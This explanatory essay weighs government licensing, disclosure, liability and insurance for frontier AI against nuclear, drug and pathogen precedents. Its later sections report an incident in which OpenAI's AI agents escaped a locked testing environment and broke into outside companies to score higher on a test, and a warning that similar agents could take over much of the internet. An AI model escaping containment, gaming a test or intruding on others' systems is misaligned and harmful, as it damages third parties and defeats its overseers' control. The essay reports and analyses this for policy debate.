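# Government control of advanced AI: who may build it, who may release it, and how to keep it from being used as a weapon

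## What governments would control, and how they control other dangerous technologies

Government control of advanced AI means that a state decides who may build the most capable AI models, who may use them and on what conditions, or can overrule a company's decisions on these matters. These models are general-purpose programs, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT, that write text and computer code and can use other software to work through a task. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can do so for the bank's engineers or for a thief. This raises the questions of whether a private company may build and release a system that could help someone disable a bank or a ministry, and whether that decision should rest with the company, with a government beforehand or with a court after the damage.

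Critical infrastructure is the set of systems a society cannot do without for long, including power, water, communications, banks and government services. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, whether by a person, a group or a state. It differs from harm that a system causes against its users' wishes, though many of the same controls would apply to both.

The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined them as highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes "could" because most of the controls in the paper have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. As the paper acknowledges,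 the definition was too loose for a statute, and legislators have since used training compute, revenue or measured capability instead.

### From chips to end use

Making such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in large data centres. A state can restrict who buys or exports the chips, and can require data centre owners to report customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

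In training, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's help and without paying to train it again. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and it gives a rough early indication of how capable the model will be. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could start with models above a very high compute threshold, and cited an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps more than any model had used by 2023. At this stage, a government could require notice of a training run, a risk assessment before it starts, or a licence. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so the government has to judge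 the developer's precautions.

Before the public can use a newly trained model, the developer's staff often use it for their own work and paid testers try it out. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. A thief can also take the weights before release. Some models may never be sold, because the developer uses them to invent something else and sells that. A government with powers only over release could not regulate any of this. It would also need inspections, security rules against theft, and tests on unreleased models.

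A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor customers' use, change the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then download it, and a government cannot recall the copies later. Meta tried something in between in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. A government could require tests before release, forbid release, or allow paid access but not publication of the weights. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models, but they think it may be prudent to hold back the weights of potentially dangerous frontier models until safe deployment is demonstrably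 feasible.

Customers use a closed model through an account and are subject to the developer's safeguards, which block dangerous requests or make the model refuse them. A method of getting around these safeguards is called a jailbreak. A government could set minimum safeguards, require checks on customers' identities, or restrict a model's riskiest abilities to approved users. It would also have to account for changes in what a model can do after it is examined. Customers train models further on their own data and connect them to search engines and other tools. Different instructions can also improve performance, as when users of earlier language models got significantly better results by telling the model to reason step by step.

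Governments can also act at the point of end use, when an attacker turns the model's output against a target. They can use old tools such as criminal law against computer intrusion, security duties for banks and ministries, and checks on the other things an attacker needs. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. The purpose of a request is easier to see at this stage than during training, when a developer cannot know whether a model's skill at writing copy will be used for a firm's internal newsletter or for propaganda.

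The practical argument for acting early is that far fewer people can make a leading model than could misuse one. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training such a model in 2023 at tens of millions of dollars. Running a finished one cost far less. A government that supervises training therefore has only a few companies to watch. But restricting training also restricts everything the model could later have been used for, including work by a bank's own engineers.

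### Three older regimes

The United States began with its strictest controls on nuclear energy. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress made it unlawful for private persons to own plants that produce fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need) and gave ownership of all such material to a new Atomic Energy Commission. Researchers could keep facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission could supply them with material in amounts too small for a weapon, and had to recall it from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Moving mined uranium required a licence unless the quantity was trivial. Congress also restricted technical information. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the present US nuclear regulator, calls the result "a virtual Government monopoly".

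Eight years later, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the U.S. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence but kept government ownership of the nuclear material. Walker and Wellock attribute the change more to fear that Britain and the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power than to a need for electricity. An applicant's work had to serve a useful purpose in proportion to the material it would consume, and the applicant had to be equipped to follow the Commission's safety standards and agree to hand over technical data. Commercial licences lasted at most forty years, and no foreign-controlled company could hold one. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back the material, or order a plant to operate, and would pay compensation for any damage caused by taking back the material or operating the plant.

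The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors in two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which required only "reasonable assurance" of safety, and after building the plant it applied for a licence to load fuel and start the reactor. The standard for the permit was loose because engineers could not yet say how radiation would affect some reactor materials, or which of several designs was best, so officials judged each application individually. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the Commission's panel of outside experts, told a congressional committee in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The Commission also had an interest in approving reactors, because Congress had told it to promote the industry. It granted a permit for an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the panel's reservations. Walker and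 Wellock conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (2024) that these competing duties gradually damaged the Commission's credibility on safety. Congress created a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in 1974.

With medicines, the state steps in later, at the point of sale. The federal statute *New drugs* forbids anyone to bring a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a 1938 law first required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe, but applications were approved automatically if the agency did not respond in time. More than 6,000 applications arrived in the first nine years. Congress removed the automatic approval in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had kept off the American market, caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. From then on, according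 to the FDA, the agency had to approve a drug before it could be sold, and makers had to prove that it worked and report harmful effects that appeared later. In its own history, the FDA attributes the passage of both laws to therapeutic disasters, though the United States narrowly escaped the second.

The US government requires permission even to possess dangerous pathogens. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, the federal rule in force in August 2026, bars anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed organism or toxin without a certificate, with some exemptions. A certificate covers one location, named agents and named activities, and the laboratory needs approval before changing any of them. It lasts at most three years. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, listed 63 agents and toxins. In 2024 it had 230 registered institutions and carried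 out 196 inspections, some of which may be unannounced. The FBI checks everyone who works with the material. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release, and they can lose their registration or face criminal penalties for violations.

This regime also grew in stages. In 1995 police arrested a microbiologist who had lied about why he was buying three vials of plague bacteria, and a year later Congress regulated transfers of dangerous biological agents. Congress passed a stricter law in 2002, after anthrax attacks had killed five people. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003. That is a good record, but the program is assessing its own work, and we can't tell from the record how many thefts there would have been without the rules.

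### Where AI fits the precedents badly

Anderljung and colleagues cite medicines as a precedent for licensing the deployment of a model. For licensing development, they cite the pathogen programme and experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them. The parallels are reasonable up to a point. Frontier models come from a few expensive facilities, as enriched uranium does, and someone can test a model before its public release.

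Model weights differ most from nuclear material in that they can be copied. The Atomic Energy Commission could weigh its uranium, lend it and take it back. Someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice and has nothing to recover. Pathogens are probably the closest comparison among older hazards because they also multiply, but growing them takes a laboratory and some skill, while running a stolen model takes suitable chips, which can be rented.

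Medicines also differ from frontier models in that a drug treats particular conditions, and researchers can run a trial to test whether it does so safely when patients take it as directed. A frontier model has no such list of uses. To assess misuse, testers have to find out what a hostile user could get from the model, and the harm would fall on people who never used it. Nearly any measure that stops bad uses also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and colleagues call the misuse-use tradeoff.

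The dangers are also hard to measure. Some skills have appeared quite suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how real this effect is, and nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do. Licensing may not have to wait for better measurement, since officials licensed nuclear reactors for years without universal standards. They relied on their own judgement instead, and the Lake Erie permit is a warning about the risks of doing so.

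### The proposal of 2023 and its retreat

The most prominent early call to license AI in this way came on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that government intervention would be critical. He proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems, PBS reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). OpenAI would have been an obvious candidate for a licence, and regulation can strengthen companies already in the market.

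That last warning appears in a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which worked the idea out in detail. They called for safety standards, reports that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, which could range from voluntary certification to fines to licences. They argued that licences would be justified only for the riskiest activities and where other methods looked inadequate, and that imposing them on the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also worried that hasty rules would become fixed too early, and that a regulator without enough expertise would come to depend on the companies it supervised.

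The US government took a more modest approach. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The reporting requirement gave the department no power to refuse permission. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, cites the order, the EU's AI Act, and British government guidance in discussing what a state could require of developers, such as risk assessments and security measures. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

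Altman's position had also changed. In May 2025 he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", testimony that Fortune (2025) described as very different from his appearance two years earlier. He focused on how the United States could keep winning, much the same consideration that had led Congress to open up nuclear power in 1954.

### Who has to prove what

The remaining proposals can be ordered by who must prove something, and when. Under the most permissive, a developer may build and release what it likes, and nobody has to prove anything until harm occurs. A prosecutor must then prove a crime, or a victim must prove fault.

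The first kind of control is compulsory disclosure. The developer must report its tests, security and accidents, and an outside auditor might check the reports. The developer still needs no one's permission to build or release a model, and an alarming report does not by itself keep the model off the market. Biden's order required this kind of disclosure.

A government can go further and test models before release, with the power to issue a stop order suspending the training, use or release of a model that the law would otherwise allow. These activities can proceed unless the government acts, and the government must justify stopping them. The 1938 drug law was a mixed case, because manufacturers had to submit evidence of safety but could sell if the FDA did nothing.

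Under a licensing system, a developer may not train, hold or release a model until it has persuaded the state to approve. Drug makers have had to do the same before selling a drug since 1962, and laboratories must do so before they keep anthrax. The choice between a stop order and a licence matters most when the evidence is poor, because if neither side can show whether a model is dangerous, a stop-order system lets the developer proceed and a licensing system does not. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was stricter than a licence. Only the state could own a full-scale nuclear plant, so a private company could not seek permission to own one.

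## The case for state control: private developers should not decide alone

People who want the state to decide think developers' own reasons to be careful are too weak when the possible harm is very large. Those reasons are that customers prefer a reliable product, employees don't want to cause a disaster, and a court can make a company pay for harm it has done. Supporters of state control argue that some models give attackers abilities that used to be scarce, and that most of the harm from an attack falls on people who neither built nor bought the model. In their view, a developer that spends time and money on prevention falls behind rivals that don't, and lawsuits afterwards can't correct this because no company could pay for a catastrophe. They conclude that the state should make every developer take the same precautions, because only a state can.

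Each step in this argument depends on an assumption that might be false, and some of its proponents have a commercial stake in the outcome.

### Scarce skills and outside victims

A model that knows a great deal about hacking adds to the danger only if attackers couldn't get equally good help elsewhere and the lack of that help was holding them back. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and worries about overregulation, argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that hacking skill was scarce. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to only a small group of firms and that is very good at finding software flaws an intruder could use. Ball points out that before Mythos, only elite specialists could do this work, some of them at spy agencies or technology firms and others selling to a black market. This doesn't establish how much damage attackers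 have done with such models.

Ball expects companies to use models like Mythos almost entirely to find and fix flaws, so the argument also depends on the assumption that attackers will benefit sooner than defenders, or that some victims can't keep up.

Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, gave a reason to expect the latter in the Financial Times around 1 December 2026. He argued that the largest financial institutions can afford advanced protection, but smaller banks, hospitals and telecommunications operators in the same system often can't. He recalled how the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 unsettled other banks. That collapse didn't involve AI, so it shows how fast financial trouble can spread but not how likely an attack is. Paulson wants regulators and developers to create a certification process for deciding whether, when and how a new model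 may be released or used. He would also require developers and infrastructure operators to report security breaches and dangerous model behaviour at the first sign. He concedes that certification will be hard because regulators are still building their technical expertise.

Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. A hospital whose network goes down had no contract with the developer and no say over its safeguards, and it can't punish the developer by buying from someone else. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar until May 2026 and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, thinks buyers supply enough discipline. In a post that Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* reproduced, he wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. This is a fair point about models that disobey their users, because no business wants to buy a program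 that breaks into another company without being told to. Market discipline works much less well against misuse, because the attacker is the customer and the model does what he asked.

### Why a careful company falls behind

Luisa Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that no company wants to slow down first. If one did, its rivals could release something better and take its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow. A company that pauses for a month now falls about a month behind, but it might fall several months behind a rival whose AI could do all of its research. She acknowledges that nobody knows whether research would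 speed up that much.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The situation could also be milder, with each company preferring to hold back as long as the others do and racing only because it fears they won't. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a formal model of two-player races in which both situations can arise, depending on factors such as how much the winner gains and how bad losing control would be. A writer in Lawfare, a US legal publication, quotes one market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, which sounds like the milder case.

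The difference affects how much power the state needs. In the milder case, inspectors might only need to confirm that everyone is holding back. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would break the agreement even if it knew the others were keeping it, so someone would need the power to stop it.

Companies' conduct so far is consistent with either reading. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more tests, though no law required it to. According to Rodriguez, it then released the model, Astra, after its testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks competition can also work in favour of safety. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes how recruits tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and the rivals then take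 an interest in it. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at the leading AI companies, including chief executives, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request was that the United States support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but they weren't asking for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

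In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say the letter assumes that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They see substantial uncertainty in these assumptions but still recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the fears proved overblown. The letter is decent evidence that people inside these companies doubt that a company can slow down alone, but signing it didn't commit anyone to supporting a licence.

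Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside companies during a test. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access and asked governments to require the other companies to do the same.

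An agreement on speed also needs at least the government's consent, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Sacks told the companies to slow down without waiting for regulation, which each could do alone. He also said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task) was for them to agree not to build it. But he rejected the antitrust exemption that Amodei wanted for such talks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which was relaying a Bloomberg interview.

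Consent may not be enough to make an agreement hold. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. Karpf expects unofficial evaluators either to be paid by people invested in Anthropic or to earn a fraction of what its staff earn and eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the result would look like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved. He also points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei's proposals would all benefit it. If Karpf is right, that is a reason to take the design of the rules away from the companies, but it doesn't weaken the case for having rules. However, a state can compel only developers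 within its reach, so an American law can't compel a laboratory abroad.

### What a court cannot collect

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs a developer $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. On average, the safeguard prevents 0.0005 × $500 billion = $250 million of damage a year. That is $50 million more than it costs, so society should want it.

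Now suppose the developer could pay at most 50 billion dollars before going bankrupt. Its expected saving from the safeguard is 0.0005 × 50 billion = 25 million dollars. A developer that considers only its own money would not spend 200 million dollars on the safeguard to save 25 million, even if every victim were certain to sue and win.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He considered four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. In the 1983 working paper, he concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained in important ways. He was writing about accidents, but his reasoning also applies to AI.

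My invented figure of 50 billion may look too low for today's leading developers. The New Indian Express reports that investors are expected to value Anthropic at more than two trillion dollars when it lists its shares. With the figures above, a developer would buy the safeguard if it stood to lose at least 400 billion, and a company worth two trillion does. For such a company, the chance of never being sued matters more than inability to pay. If victims could trace only half of these disasters to the developer, its expected saving would be 125 million dollars even if it could pay for all the damage, and the safeguard would again cost more than it saved. This is quite plausible in cases of misuse, because the developer can blame the criminal who carried out the attack, and the hospital may never learn which model the criminal used. Inability to pay is more of a problem with small developers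 and with disasters even larger than the one in the example.

Shavell's other two points tend to favour lawsuits. Courts act only after harm has happened, while inspectors have to check everyone. A developer also usually knows its own product better than an official does. If the disaster would really cost 100 billion dollars, the safeguard would prevent only 50 million dollars of damage a year, and a regulator who insisted on it would waste 150 million. Nobody has good figures for the chance or the cost of an AI catastrophe, so a regulator could easily make this mistake.

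### Would insurance or stricter liability be enough?

Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from liability law. He wrote that it is in developers' own interest to be careful because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that they could face civil and even criminal cases over unsafe technology. The European Union's strict liability rules will make such cases easier because a victim won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules start on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

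This helps when a developer would otherwise avoid paying because nobody could prove fault. It doesn't help a victim who can't identify the model, and it doesn't increase the amount a bankrupt company can pay. Larger damages don't help either once a judgment exceeds everything the company owns.

Insurance is a better answer. If an insurer covered the whole 500 billion dollars and could see whether the developer had installed the safeguard, it could charge about 250 million dollars a year less for a developer that had. The developer would then spend 200 million to get the discount. But a company has little reason to insure against claims it could never pay, so a legislature would have to make the cover compulsory. The insurer would need to be able to pay 500 billion dollars itself, put a price on an event that has never happened, and inspect models and safeguards in some detail. This may be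 a good system, but it is a form of state control, because the state forbids developers to operate without a policy and the insurers decide what counts as safe.

Ball worries about overreaction but accepts that tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wronged) often deals badly with catastrophic risks that are unlikely in any given year. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". Shavell had similarly concluded in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits deter too little. I find this convincing as an argument for some regulation, but it doesn't settle whether compulsory disclosure would be enough or whether developers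 should need a licence.

### Misuse and loss of control call for different rules

Much of the argument so far is about criminals and hostile states using a model as a weapon. Other supporters of state control are more afraid that people will lose control of the AI itself, and they want different things from the state.

If misuse is the problem, the danger begins when someone hostile gets access to a model. The state can therefore let a company train a very capable model, provided the company guards the weights, and then regulate who uses it and with what safeguards. On this view, giving Mythos to a few chosen firms makes sense because they can repair their software before attackers have anything similar.

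The danger of losing control of a model can begin before it has any customers. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. Neither checks on customers' identities nor a rule that applied only at release would have helped. People who fear loss of control therefore want rules about training, companies' internal use of models, and letting AI do AI research. Some would prefer a speed limit to a safety checkpoint because, Rodriguez explains, a model that fails the check already exists, and it could escape or hackers could steal it.

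In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block the release of those that fail safety tests. He wrote that stricter measures might be necessary if the models came to look more like nuclear material. By November, his principles for legislation included a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI has also proposed legislation.

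Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, signed an open letter calling for a stricter measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and more than 50,000 people had signed it by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Such a ban is aimed mainly at loss of control, and would leave on the market any existing model that can help a thief break into a small bank.

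### Who should decide

Even if every company bought every safeguard worth having, there would still be an objection to letting companies decide alone. A model that could help someone shut down a country's power supply gives its owner something close to a weapon, and democracies don't normally let company heads decide who may have weapons. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but they can't remove Dario Amodei from Anthropic or Sam Altman from OpenAI.

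Amodei accepts at least part of this argument, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Karpf is willing to believe that Amodei means well but still objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation. The argument applies even if nobody is careless or greedy. But it depends on having a government that answers to the public and a way to separate weapons-grade abilities from ordinary dangerous ones, since companies make many decisions about cars and chemicals that can kill people.

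Concern for legitimacy also counts against some kinds of government involvement. Ball reports that the US government asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more firms, but did not object when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone. Officials may well have judged both models correctly, but an informal request gives the public no rule to read and the company no clear way to appeal. A statute with published criteria would be more legitimate. Amodei would let the government block a model only for four named risks, and would add protection against political favouritism. Ball also notes that governments sometimes keep software flaws secret so that their own spies can use them, which gives them an interest in insecure software that no other legitimate body has.

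An elected government may also decide to leave the companies alone. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and claimed that the industry was already sufficiently regulated, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. People who want state control only because elected leaders should decide have to accept that decision, at least until the next election, but those who want it because of the 500-billion-dollar disaster don't have to and will keep arguing that the president is wrong.

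## The case against: punish misuse and strengthen defences instead

Some people who expect criminals to use AI to break into hospitals still want the state to leave AI developers alone. They think the state should help hospitals fix weaknesses in their systems before an attack and punish anyone who breaks in. Companies could build and release any model, though a court might make them pay damages for carelessness. Supporters argue that a model's danger depends on who uses it and for what, and that attackers get in through weaknesses somebody could have fixed. They add that defenders need the best models too, and that requiring approval would mostly protect large companies from small ones.

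### A tool and its user

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because firms and institutions take that long to reorganise around it. They also think the risks come mostly from using AI rather than developing it, so they would regulate risky uses. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

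In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan answered Derek Thompson, a journalist who thought AI was abnormal enough to justify keeping some models off the market. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that a measure needs more justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, if the burden falls on someone other than the wrongdoer, or if officials bypass the normal process of government to impose it. A ban on releasing a model meets the first two conditions, because it stops a company that may have hurt nobody and takes the model away from everyone who would have used it well. The third condition mostly doesn't apply if Congress itself passes the law, as it did for drugs and nuclear power.

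The first objection also weakens once the harm has happened, and Kapoor and Narayanan were writing two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to do it, which raises another difficulty, because a law that punishes misuse cannot punish anyone if no person intended the crime. Chris Painter, head of the nonprofit METR, which studies AI companies' models, told a Senate hearing in September that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

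### Repairing the weaknesses

Kapoor and Narayanan would rely mainly on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best evidence is the history of computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars of damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software makers improved their browsers and operating systems, tested them automatically, got better at distributing fixes, and paid outsiders who reported flaws.

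Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something fails. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders had more access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a core part of defence. Language models build on these tools, so it is fair to ask why the models should need different rules.

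One answer is that the older tools left much of the hard work to people. If free tools had let anyone break in, hacking skill wouldn't have stayed as scarce as Ball says it was before Mythos. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough and that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

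The slow adoption they describe is a further problem because it holds back defenders more than attackers. As they now note, an attacker can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Hospitals have to wait, often for good reasons. The 2025 essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that has learned to be careful about new AI will probably also be slow to use it for defence.

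Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they want investment in expert teams that use AI to look for weaknesses in them. They also concede that the US federal government is bad at this work, because Congress has to provide money and many agencies have to cooperate. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. Kapoor and Narayanan are candid about the problem, but their plan still depends on a government that hasn't yet done what the plan requires. Narayanan is more relaxed about catastrophic risks in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank audience, where he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track."

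### What delay costs defenders

Suppose the state holds back a model for six months because it is good at finding software flaws. A bank's engineers can't use it during that time, and many flaws go unfixed. If an attacker steals the model or gets a similar one abroad before its release, the delay has helped him. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI but reaches a similar conclusion about policy. It argues that because AI isn't normal, slowing defenders down while adversaries speed up would be a mistake.

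According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the US government made a similar mistake with encryption. It restricted exports of software that scrambles messages, arguing that criminals could use it to hide. It also proposed that such software include a way in for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Encryption is an easier case than AI, though, because it mostly protects its user, while a model that finds flaws can help someone attack a stranger.

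Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments can hold models back for long. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They think publicly available AI trails the best models by a few months at most. To get more time than that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of control where the restrictions would end, and whether they would cover the movement of researchers. They fear that a country that relied on keeping models scarce, without improving its defences, would suffer more if someone discovered a cheap way to train them.

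This reasoning supports open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send patient records or a list of its security weaknesses to an outside company, and no supplier or government can cut off its access. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, since a free model can draw customers away from rivals that charge for access. But nobody can cut off a criminal who has downloaded the model either, and the hospital still needs someone who knows how to use it.

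### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

Suppose that getting a model approved costs any company $20 million in tests and lawyers (the figures here are invented). That is 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but half for one that takes in $40 million. Waiting for approval also hurts a newcomer more, because it has to pay its staff and rent chips before it has anything to sell.

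A large company may welcome a rule that costs it money, because the rule costs its future rivals more. It can also afford to send people to every consultation and hire the regulator's former officials. This can lead an agency to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* expects heavy regulation of AI to end this way, with less innovation and more power for the best-connected firms.

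A threshold resolves part of this objection. Biden's reporting order applied only to very large training runs, and a company that can pay for one can probably pay for tests. But a company hoping to grow past the threshold would still need investors to finance a model that an official might later forbid. Compulsory disclosure creates much less uncertainty of this kind than a licence, so people who worry about capture can reasonably accept disclosure and oppose licensing. Ball is one example. In May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, called for mandatory safety audits of frontier models in a New York Times article that AI Law Wiki (2026) summarised.

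### The Trump administration's version

President Trump's administration has adopted much of this case and added the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House wanted American companies "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". An executive order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that fifty different sets of state rules would be especially hard on start-ups. In the White House's fact sheet on the order, Trump called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. This is a good argument for one set of rules, but those rules could be strict or lax. When Trump signed another order on AI and security in June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)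 still described Biden's policies as "overreaching and harmful".

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He has ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't refer to machines that outperform people at everything. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the force's other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael; and the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

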